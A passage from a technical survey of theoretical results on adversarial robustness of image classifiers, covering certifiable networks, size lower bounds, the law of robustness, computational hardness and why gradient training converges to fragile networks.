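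The minimum distance from test images to training images of other classes is slightly larger than the separation within the training sets. Yang and colleagues report values of 0.812 for MNIST, 0.220 for CIFAR-10, 0.110 for SVHN and 0.224 for Restricted ImageNet, all above 2ε. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than the classification tasks.

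### Networks whose robustness is easy to verify

Uniform closeness guarantees that a robust network exists, but a user who is handed one may be unable to confirm that it is robust. Interval arithmetic is one of the cheapest ways to try. It replaces each input coordinate with the range of values an attacker can give it, and then calculates a range for every unit in turn:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

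−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

If the final range for the score lies entirely above 0, no change within the ε-ball can make the score negative. The range contains every value the score can take, but it may be far too wide. For example, x − x is always 0, but when x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as if they could vary independently.

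The result therefore depends on how a network computes its function. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give two ReLU networks for the function that is 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. For inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 1], for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other. A simple pair that behaves this way is

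ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(x))

where the second network computes ReLU(x) in two separate units. Its last ReLU receives 1 − [0, 1.5] + [0, 0.5] = [−0.5, 1.5]. An ordinary approximation theorem can't distinguish these networks, because they compute the same function.

Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any δ > 0, some ReLU network gives interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. They cut f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and approximate each slice with a sum of bumps capped at 1. The interval bounds for a slice are off by at most the slice's height. They are exact for any slice that lies well above or well below all the values f takes in the box, so only a few slices near the minimum and maximum add to the error. In their example, f(x) = −x³ + 3x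 runs from −2 to 2 when x is between −1 and 1. With five slices, the computed range is [−2, 1.2], which is within the permitted error of 1.6.

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to most activations in use, including the logistic function and smooth relatives of the ReLU. An activation qualifies if it can be used to build a function that levels off at both ends, such as σ(1 − σ(−x)) for the ReLU. Their construction uses 4d + 2 ReLUs per bump, compared with the 10d − 3 they count in the construction by Baader and colleagues. But the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can construct such a network in general, even when starting from a network that is already robust.

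Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit on certification with interval arithmetic that adding units cannot remove. In a simple example, a positive point lies at 0 and negative points lie at −2 and 2. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can correctly classify every input at a distance less than 1 from each point. Its score is continuous and changes sign at −1 and 1, so it must be exactly 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points like these, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some smaller interval strictly between them also includes that value. Here that value is 0, so the certificate fails on the smaller interval even though the network classifies every input in it correctly.

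They present this as an explanation for the poor results of certified training, in which developers train networks to pass such checks. In 2021, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, against more than 95% clean accuracy for ordinary networks. But the three-point result can't account for this gap, because it rules out certificates only when they must hold for every radius up to half the separation. For a radius of 0.9 in the three-point example, one can choose a target that equals ±1 throughout the three balls, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues then guarantees a network that interval arithmetic can certify. On CIFAR-10, the usual ε is less than a third of half the separation.

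The theorem for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. For any radius α up to 1, interval arithmetic cannot certify any such network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. One hidden layer is enough to represent a robust function here, so the extra depth is needed only to make robustness easy to verify.

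All of these proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding makes networks more expressive. A floating-point format can represent only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1. On inputs in that range, a floating-point network can exactly equal any target function whose values are rounded to the same format, and its interval bounds are exact too. The target may be discontinuous, so the network can be a true step function. The three-point limit no longer applies, because its proof relies on continuity.

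The theorem covers ReLU, logistic and most other common activations, and even the identity function, σ(x) = x. A network of identity units is linear in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic, adding a small number to a much larger one can leave the larger number unchanged. A sequence of additions and multiplications can therefore send all inputs below a threshold to one value and all inputs above it to another. Hwang and colleagues use these thresholds to build indicator functions for boxes, then combine the indicators to build the target function.

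It follows that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, some network makes the same predictions on the data and passes an interval check. This is weaker evidence about training than it sounds, because the construction uses an indicator for every box of inputs on which the target exceeds a given level, and the 32-bit format has about two billion values between −1 and 1 for each coordinate. Hwang and colleagues note that the best provably robust networks are still below 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary networks exceed 99%.

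### Networks with a limit on their slope

A limit on a network's Lipschitz constant provides another kind of certificate. If the network's score at an input is 1 and its slope is at most K, the certified radius is at least 1/K. Designers can set this limit by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network is then 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying its output by K changes the limit to K.

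For a layer of weights, this means restricting a matrix norm. In ℓ∞, the absolute values of the weights going into each unit must sum to at most 1. The usual universal approximation proofs violate this limit because they use steep ramps, which need large weights. But Yang and colleagues showed that a robust classifier doesn't need a steep function, so a network that obeys the limit should still be able to represent one.

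Limiting the slope of a ReLU network restricts the functions it can represent more than expected. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices can't increase ℓ2 length and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on each unit separately. They proved that if such a network has a slope of magnitude 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. These networks therefore can't represent the absolute value |x|, which has a slope of magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero but isn't linear. Huster, Chiang and Chadha had already shown that ReLU networks can't represent |x| under the ℓ∞ restriction either.

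A network's slope is a product of contributions from its layers, and no layer can contribute more than 1, so the overall slope can reach 1 only if every layer contributes exactly 1. A ReLU passes on the full slope when its input is positive and none of it when its input is negative. A ReLU network can therefore keep its full slope only if the units that matter always receive positive inputs, which makes them linear.

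The three-point example shows how the weight limit can weaken the certificate. The score 1 − |x| is positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. It has a slope of 1 and a value of ±1 at the data, so it certifies a radius of 1, the largest possible. Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the output unit two weights of 1, which together exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Halving the whole score to ½ − |x|/2 meets the limit and keeps the decision boundary at −1 and 1, so the classifier is just as robust. But its scores at the data are now ±½ and the guaranteed slope limit is still 1, so the certificate covers a radius of only 0.5.

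Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the full slope, but it is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. With groups of two, the network can compute x and −x, sort them, and output the larger one, which is |x|, while keeping all its weights within the limit.

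Anil and colleagues proved that under the ℓ∞ restriction on weights, with a suitable first layer, GroupSort networks can come arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. The main step is to show that if two functions can be represented, so can their maximum and minimum, which are obtained by running the two networks side by side and sorting their outputs. This construction fails under the ℓ2 restriction, because stacking two permitted weight matrices can produce one whose norm is too large. They left that case open, although in their experiments they had found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

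Later work reduced the size of these networks. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) proves that three layers are enough in ℓ∞ if each sort covers the whole layer. The proof uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function is a minimum of maximums of linear functions. In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks failed even on a surface made of three planes. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2020) shows that sorting networks can represent every Lipschitz piecewise linear function exactly, and derives upper bounds on the depth and size required.

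Anil and colleagues also tested whether trained networks benefit from this extra power. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on a task whose optimal solution is a set of high-dimensional cones, with a best possible result of 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks reached 0.49, networks that sort pairs of activations reached 0.88, and networks that sort whole layers reached 1.00. On MNIST, they allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the ReLU network's largest slope at the training images was only about 8.

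Networks that sort a whole layer represent some functions more compactly than networks that sort pairs, but Anil and colleagues found them often harder to train. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) also notes that the two are equally expressive in principle, since repeated sorting of pairs can sort a whole layer.

### Size, data and weights

An existence proof can use any number of units. The box-by-box network for MNIST needs 188 million ReLUs to handle 60,000 images, and dividing up the whole input space would take more boxes than any computer could store. These counts are for particular constructions, and only a lower bound on size could rule out much smaller robust networks.

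The proofs also take the target function as given, whereas a learner has only examples. The box-by-box network, for instance, gives a score of 0 to any new image outside all the boxes. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof has a similar problem, because it uses the distance to every possible member of each class, including images nobody has collected. A learner with only a training set can measure the distance to the nearest training example instead, but this gives a different classifier.

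*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even when one exists and ordinary learning works well. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A single learning algorithm also finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy for every distribution in the family. That classifier can predict the label from the sign of one coordinate, so the algorithm can achieve perfect clean accuracy without finding the robust classifier.

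The proofs set the weights by formula, and Baader and colleagues say explicitly that they offer no training method. They argue that if developers fail to find a certifiable network for a function that is already robust, either the network was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful, but their theorem gives no way to determine which.

The bump construction is a poor starting point for gradient descent. If a box is in the wrong place and no training image falls on its sloping sides, moving the box slightly changes none of the scores. The gradient of the loss with respect to the box's position is therefore zero, and gradient descent doesn't move the box. Attacking the training images helps only if an attacked image lands on one of those sides.

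## How large and how hard to compute a robust network is

A robust network is of little use if it is too large to store or takes too long to find. Some theorems set lower limits on the size of a robust network, and others show that finding one takes exponential time for certain tasks. How much these theorems limit image classifiers depends on their assumptions about the data.

### Fitting the training set and classifying new inputs

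Let N be the number of training examples and d the number of input coordinates. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that if ε is less than a quarter of the separation, a ReLU network with about Nd non-zero parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can correctly classify every point within ε of each training example. For MNIST, Nd is 47 million. They also proved that some datasets with the same N and d need at least roughly √(Nd) parameters, which is about 7,000 for MNIST's N and d.

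Being correct on all new inputs can take a far larger network. There are 2^784 images made of 784 pure black or white pixels, and any two are 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the classes are well separated however the images are labelled. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points on which the family can produce every possible labelling. For ReLU networks with P parameters, it is at most on the order of P². A family that can produce every labelling of these images therefore needs about 2^392 parameters, or 10^118.

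This argument doesn't involve an attacker. Li and colleagues proved a general version of it, which shows that separation alone does not make even ordinary classification feasible. They point out that photographs must have structure beyond separation, since ordinary networks can classify them.

Their main theorem therefore assumes that a hyperplane separates the classes, which makes perfect clean accuracy easy. Even so, for some such distributions, low robust error requires a number of parameters exponential in d, however small ε is. The theorem covers any family of classifiers whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, so switching to another common activation wouldn't help.

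The limit is milder when the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions. A network size exponential in k is then sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If each dimension doubled the required size, 10 dimensions would multiply it by about 1,000, and 784 dimensions by about 10^236. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, so it can't be used to calculate the size needed for a real dataset.

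Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops between training and test images because practical networks can't represent the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues had blamed training methods, arguing that a robust classifier with a gentle slope exists. Li and colleagues answer that a gentle slope doesn't guarantee that a reasonably sized network can represent the function. They are right, but their lower bound holds for specially chosen distributions, and they did not show that photographs resemble them. A shortage of training data, which Schmidt and colleagues proposed as an explanation, would produce the same drop.

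### How the size grows with the radius

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the number of parameters needed to fit a training set robustly depends on the radius. They measure the ℓ2 radius as a fraction ρ of half the separation, so the balls around the closest points with opposite labels touch at ρ = 1. The table gives numbers of parameters that suffice, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the parameters needed just to read the input.

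| Radius as a fraction of half the separation | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|
| ρ up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| ρ from there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·√ρ, with errors on a tiny part of some balls |
| ρ above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ |

Fitting the points without robustness also takes about √N parameters, so robustness at the smallest radii requires roughly no extra parameters. For a dataset with the dimensions of MNIST, however, the first row ends at ρ = 0.0000001 and the second at ρ = 0.007. The parameter count in the last row can exceed the Nd of Li and colleagues partly because Kim and colleagues also count weights that are zero.

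They also proved a lower bound, using a simple dataset. One class contains only the origin, and the other contains the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A single unit that adds up the coordinates separates the classes, but its boundary is only 1/(2√d) from the origin.

A more robust network needs a wider first layer. If the first layer has m units and m is less than d, the input can move in some directions without changing any unit. Two inputs that differ only in such a direction get the same output. Kim and colleagues show that a line through the origin in one of these directions passes within √(m/d) of one of the d points. The attacker can move both that point and the origin by ρ/2, a total of ρ. The network can therefore be robust only if ρ is at most √(m/d), which means m must be at least ρ²d.

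With d = 784 and ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 196 units, which together have 153,664 weights. About 2.3 billion weights are enough for 60,000 examples, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The hardest dataset of this size could require any number in between.

The network in the middle row of the table projects the data down to a few dimensions, cuts that space into a grid, numbers the cells and looks up the label for each number. The cell number should jump at each cell boundary, but ReLU networks are continuous, so this one uses a steep ramp instead. If a ball straddles a boundary, the part of it on the ramp may get the wrong label. A steeper ramp shrinks that part but doesn't remove it, and an attacker can search for it. Kim and colleagues show that adding threshold units, which can jump, removes these errors with about the same number of parameters. Earlier ReLU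 constructions also avoid the errors at these radii, but they use more parameters, about N.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower bound that does not rely on a specially chosen dataset. It assumes instead that the labels are noisy. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain random noise with variance σ². If a model with P parameters fits the training labels with a mean squared error of at most σ² − γ, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at least about

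(γ/σ)·√(Nd/P)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The inputs are scaled to have a length of about 1. A model with N parameters can have enough freedom to fit the labels, but its slope must then be on the order of √d. Keeping the slope constant as d grows takes about Nd parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians and the uniform distribution on a sphere. It means that a function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and a function has Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the function can't equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, because one of the shares is at most about exp(−d/L²). Its chance of fitting all N labels is therefore at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) functions that differ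 noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

exp(P − Nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about Nd/P. The bound is nearly the best possible, because placing one smooth bump on each example fits any labels with N(d + 1) parameters and a slope bounded by a constant.

Bubeck and Sellke guessed that MNIST digits vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions rather than 784, which puts Nd roughly between 1 million and 10 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks became robust at sizes between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, which has 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model needs 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Existing robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

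They call these comparisons "highly speculative". The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They cite a measurement of about 40 dimensions, which would give only 560 million parameters, but warn that a surface of small extent behaves as if it had more dimensions. The experiments also measured robust test accuracy in ℓ∞, whereas the law concerns training error and slope in ℓ2.

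The law also assumes noise in the data. Without noise, a small and smooth model might fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

Step-like functions can be very steep in the gap between classes and still be robust, so a limit on the Lipschitz constant is not very informative about them. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their theorem covers finite families of classifiers, which may be discontinuous, and P now stands for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. For networks with P₀ parameters of 32 bits each, P is at most 22P₀.

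Suppose a classifier's error rate on the training data is at least γ lower than the best rate any member of the family achieves on new data. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, the average distance from data points to the classifier's decision boundary is at most on the order of (1/γ)·√(P/(Nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger (the second also depends slightly on γ). When P is close to N, this distance shrinks like 1/√d, and keeping it constant again requires P of about Nd. Sharper steps therefore don't remove the size requirement for a model that fits noisy labels.

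The original law assumes that weights grow no faster than a power of N and d, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with larger weights that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks however large their weights are. If such a network has m hidden units and fits noisy labels on data drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(N/m), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes can't cancel everywhere. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't change slope by more than 2L at any bend, which limits the effective weight of every unit.

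### When the robust answer is hard to compute

Nakkiran's second construction creates a larger gap between clean and robust classification than the rounding example did. Each input consists of n random bits, z, and one extra coordinate. The label is g(z), where g is a function that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance in less than exponential time. For example, g can be a random function. The extra coordinate equals ε·g(z), so a classifier that reads only that coordinate is always right.

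An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can set the extra coordinate to 0, so the classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits. If ε is below ½, a robust classifier exists, because rounding recovers the bits and a lookup table can supply g. For 100 bits, that table has about 10^30 entries. Better training can't help, because no network of practical size could compute g(z).

In other tasks the robust classifier is hard to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) showed in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a shortage of examples is often not the obstacle. Suppose a task is one of M possible tasks, each with a known robust classifier. A learner can try all M classifiers on the training data and keep the one with the lowest robust error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of M. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, M is essentially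 2^d, so about d examples are enough, but trying every classifier takes time exponential in d.

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task for which they could rule out a large class of faster methods. The inputs look Gaussian except within a hidden subspace, where the two classes are far apart but share many of their moments (averages of powers and products of the coordinates) with a Gaussian. A learner that finds the subspace can be robust to large changes, but simple statistics don't reveal the subspace. A linear classifier that is accurate on clean inputs is still easy to learn.

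The proof by Bubeck and colleagues covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data that may each be slightly wrong. They count logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent among these algorithms. To become robust even to small changes, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the averages are exponentially precise. Making the network larger doesn't help, since the limit applies to how the algorithm uses data. The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these methods too, but could not prove it.

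Cryptography provides tasks that are hard for every efficient algorithm, under standard assumptions. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn describe a classification task in which each input from the first class is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, and each input from the second is a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit reveals the label, but if an attacker overwrites it, the classifier must tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, which is infeasible without a secret key.

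*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that even with the key, the known classifier is efficient only if the attacker changes a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. The paper adds error-correcting codes to create tasks in which an efficient classifier withstands changes to one eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that does better than guessing. This result assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

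Computational limits can also constrain the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a classifier that has adversarial examples, but no efficient attacker can find them without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption.

### Networks of fixed dimensions

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, make the stronger claim that deep learning produces unstable classifiers even though stable ones exist. Their journal version (2025) has the same two main theorems.

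Theorem 2.2 concerns ReLU networks whose dimensions, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each, are fixed in advance. For certain classification tasks and sufficiently large samples, three things hold with high probability:

- Some network of these dimensions classifies all the training and test inputs correctly.
- Every network of these dimensions, however someone obtained it, fails on at least q of those inputs after an arbitrarily small change.
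- A network of other dimensions is correct on all the inputs and in a small ball around each.

The proof uses points close to a line, at positions such as 1/1.5, 1/2.5, 1/3.5 and so on, with alternating labels. A second coordinate is 0 for one class and a tiny number δ for the other. A small network can read the label from the second coordinate and ignore the position. If an attacker erases δ, only the position is left. Along a line, a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, and their number is at most

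(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…

where N₁, N₂, … are the numbers of units in the hidden layers. Within one piece the score only rises or only falls, so it can't be right on three neighbouring points with alternating labels. With enough points, every network of the given dimensions must make mistakes. A larger network can have enough pieces to classify the points by position.

The theorem therefore limits architecture rather than optimisation, since even an optimiser that always found the best network of the given dimensions would fail. Bastounis and colleagues say the result shows that stable networks exist but deep learning methods do not find them, because developers fix the dimensions before training. The theorem does not rule out choosing a larger network after seeing the data and training it successfully.

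The theorem's numerical conditions are also far from those in practice. It requires the training and test sets together to contain at least C·(q·(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…)^(3/2) inputs, where C is an unspecified constant. If C and q are both 1, it requires about 1,000 inputs for a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, but about 10^30 for one with ten such layers. Even when this condition holds, the theorem guarantees failures on only 99 of a million inputs for the network with one hidden layer.

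The stable network is guaranteed to withstand only tiny changes to its input. If n is the size of the larger of the two sets divided by the permitted probability of failure, the guaranteed radius is (Cn)^(−4). With a million training examples, a 10% probability of failure and C equal to 1, the radius is 10^(−28), whereas neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart. The radius shrinks as the sets grow because larger samples contain points packed more tightly near zero. The theorem does not establish that any network is stable against attacks larger than this radius.

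Theorem 3.4 (3.5 in the journal version) shows that, for any fixed dimensions, there are training sets for which a network that nearly minimises the training loss exists, but no randomised algorithm can compute its outputs on the training points with a probability above ½. The theorem applies only when the number of training points is at least three times the product that limits the number of pieces.

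The difficulty is that the algorithm can read each input to any number of digits, but never exactly. A network of the given dimensions can fit all the labels if δ is positive but not if δ is 0. The best outputs in the two cases are different, but the algorithm can't distinguish a δ of 0 from one too small to show up in the digits it has read. Bastounis and colleagues defend this model of computation by pointing out that computers store even 1/3 only approximately. But the pixel values of a digital image are whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly, so an algorithm can check whether two of them differ.

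Bastounis and colleagues stress that Theorem 3.4 applies to every possible algorithm, so it has nothing to do with local minima. It concerns the ordinary training loss, not robustness. It shows that proving a network exists does not always give a way to compute it, but it is not evidence that gradient descent fails to find robust image classifiers.

### Whether images resemble the hard cases

Researchers designed most of these tasks to be hard, so they may have little in common with classifying photographs. People recognise photographs despite small changes, which Bubeck and colleagues and Nakkiran take as evidence that robust classifiers exist. Human vision is also fast, so computing a robust answer probably doesn't take exponentially long. But that isn't evidence that an algorithm can learn a robust classifier from a few million labelled images.

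Degwekar and colleagues make the objection more precise. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task can be used to build a one-way function, and so to encrypt messages with a shared key. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded cryptography, and they suggest that for natural tasks researchers "just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". Their proof uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", under which a single efficient attacker must defeat every efficiently learned classifier. Image classification could be hard to learn robustly in a weaker sense without yielding cryptography. Their definition of "efficient" is also coarse. It includes any running time that grows as a power of the input size, and some of those are too long to be practical.

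Nakkiran concedes that a function requiring exponential time is unlikely to appear in nature, but argues that g only has to be too hard for the networks in use, in which case a larger network might succeed. This is plausible for images, but the construction can't be used to test it.

Bastounis and colleagues emphasise that their theorem holds for uncountably many classification functions and distributions, but that doesn't make it very general, because the functions in their proof differ only in a number a between ½ and 1, an interval that contains uncountably many numbers. Their argument about the mechanism is stronger. In their construction, as in Nakkiran's, an accurate network relies on a feature that predicts the label but that a tiny change can erase, and they cite experimental evidence of such features in real image data. This evidence supports the explanation of why ordinary training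 produces fragile classifiers, but it doesn't show that an image's remaining features are too hard to use, which is what makes robustness infeasible in the constructions.

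## What gradient training provably converges to

In some simple cases, researchers can prove which function gradient descent produces from random starting weights. Several of these proofs cover datasets where a robust network is easy to write down but training converges to a fragile one.

### Networks close to their random starting weights

Take a network with k hidden units and the score

f(x) = (a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x)) / √k

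Each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, each w_j consists of d independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, and the input x has length √d. About half the units are active, and the score and its gradient with respect to x both have a typical size of about 0.7. If the gradient stays roughly constant, moving x by a distance of about 1 can bring the score to zero. For d = 10,000, x has length 100, so the change is only about 1% of that.

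The gradient changes only when a unit switches on or off. Moving x by 1 shifts a typical w_j·x by about 0.01, which switches only about 0.3% of the units in a very wide network. The gradient therefore stays roughly constant, and the random network is nearly linear over a region large enough to contain the attack.

Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that such attacks exist for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks*, removed that restriction for two layers. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to deeper networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, and showed that the attacks work because these networks are very close to linear. Montanari and Wu (2022) covered networks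 of any width and many other activations, using a proof that doesn't depend on near-linearity.

These theorems support the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, but only for untrained networks. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, object that properties of random networks may not hold after training. Networks do stay close to the random case under lazy training, in which a very wide network may need only a slight change to each weight to fit the data. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds With Lazy Training* that a single gradient step on the input still fools such networks, even when they classify new inputs well. Networks in practical use usually move further from their starting weights, so they need a different analysis.

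### The margin that training increases

The main tool is a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019), which Ji and Telgarsky (2020) strengthened. It applies to homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number α multiplies its score by a fixed power of α. For a two-layer ReLU network, that power is 2. This scaling never changes the sign of the score, so only the direction of the parameters affects the classification.

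Suppose gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss reaches a point where the loss is low and every training example has the correct label. From then on, the loss falls towards zero, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of a stationary point of the following problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of all the weights and biases together. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one. The problem amounts to maximising the parameter-space margin, which is the smallest correct score relative to the size of the parameters.

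In a linear classifier without a constant term, the distance from the boundary to the closest data point is the smallest correct score divided by ‖w‖₂. A larger parameter-space margin is therefore the same as a larger ℓ2 robustness margin. Vardi and colleagues show that the two margins can conflict in networks with a hidden layer.

### A dataset of 3,333 orthogonal points

Suppose the input dimension d is 10,000 and there are 3,333 training points of length 100, all at right angles to each other and split as evenly as possible between two classes. Any two points are about 141 apart, so no classifier can have a robustness margin above 71 at every point.

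Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network with one hidden unit per training point. The unit for point x_j computes ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1), and its output weight is the label y_j. At x_j, the value inside this unit's ReLU is 1, so it outputs 1. The value inside every other unit's ReLU is −1, so those units output 0. Moving the input by a distance r changes each of these values by at most 0.02r, so no move shorter than 50 can turn off the correct unit or turn on another one. Their general theorem guarantees only 25 here because its proof keeps each value at least ½ away from zero, where the unit switches on or off.

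For comparison, consider the linear classifier that adds up the labelled points:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_m·x_m)/d

It also gives every training point a score of ±1. But w has length √(m/d) = 0.58, so changing the input by √(d/m) = 1.7 is enough to reach the boundary. Spread evenly over the 10,000 coordinates, that change is 0.017 per coordinate, compared with 0.5 for the robust network.

A two-layer network can behave in almost the same way with one unit per class. The table compares this network with two others that have one unit per point. For each network, it gives the smallest ½‖θ‖² that can be reached by rescaling each unit's input and output weights without changing the function.

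| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, with a bias of −1 | 3,334 | 50 |
| One unit per point, no bias | 33 | 2.4 |
| One unit per class, no bias | 0.8 | 1.7 |

All three give every training point a score of ±1, so the one with the smallest parameters has the largest parameter-space margin. It is also the least robust. The bias provides robustness by keeping a unit off until the input is close to that unit's point. Without it, every other point's unit is right at the threshold, and an attacker can turn on all the units of the wrong class with tiny changes to the input.

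The biases add a lot to these values partly because the inputs are so long. If the points had length 1, the values would be about 7,500 for the robust network and 82 for the fragile network with one unit per class, so the fragile network would still have the larger margin.

These three networks are only examples of the conflict, but the theorem by Vardi and colleagues covers every stationary point of the margin problem. At a stationary point, each unit's weights are a combination of training points. Units that raise the score add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and units that lower the score do the reverse. Moving a positive example in the direction of −(y₁x₁ + … + y_m·x_m) lowers the input to every unit that raises the score and increases the input to every unit that lowers it. The same direction fools the linear classifier, and a change of the same order, √(d/m), is enough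 to fool the network.

The theorem does not state the constant, but the proof gives one. For the 3,333 points, a change of at most 4.6 brings the score to zero at every training point. The robust network withstands changes more than ten times as large.

The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow fits the data. It also holds for the best possible solution of the margin problem, so on data like these, a better optimiser for the same problem would still not produce a robust network. This counts against the hope of Goodfellow and colleagues that more powerful optimisation alone would help, although a method with a different implicit bias might.

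The same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow can reach on a given dataset, and it works on every training point, with only its sign changing between points. Researchers had already seen in practice that attacks often transfer between networks and that a single perturbation can change the labels of many images.

### How far the orthogonal case extends

The theorem requires training points of length √d whose number m is at most

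(d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. Orthogonal points have p = 0, which is why the example stops at 3,333. Random points are much more restricted. In 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random points of length 100 is typically about 100, and the theorem covers only about a dozen such points. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which the limit applies only to the points with the smallest correct score, but it guarantees attacks only on those points.

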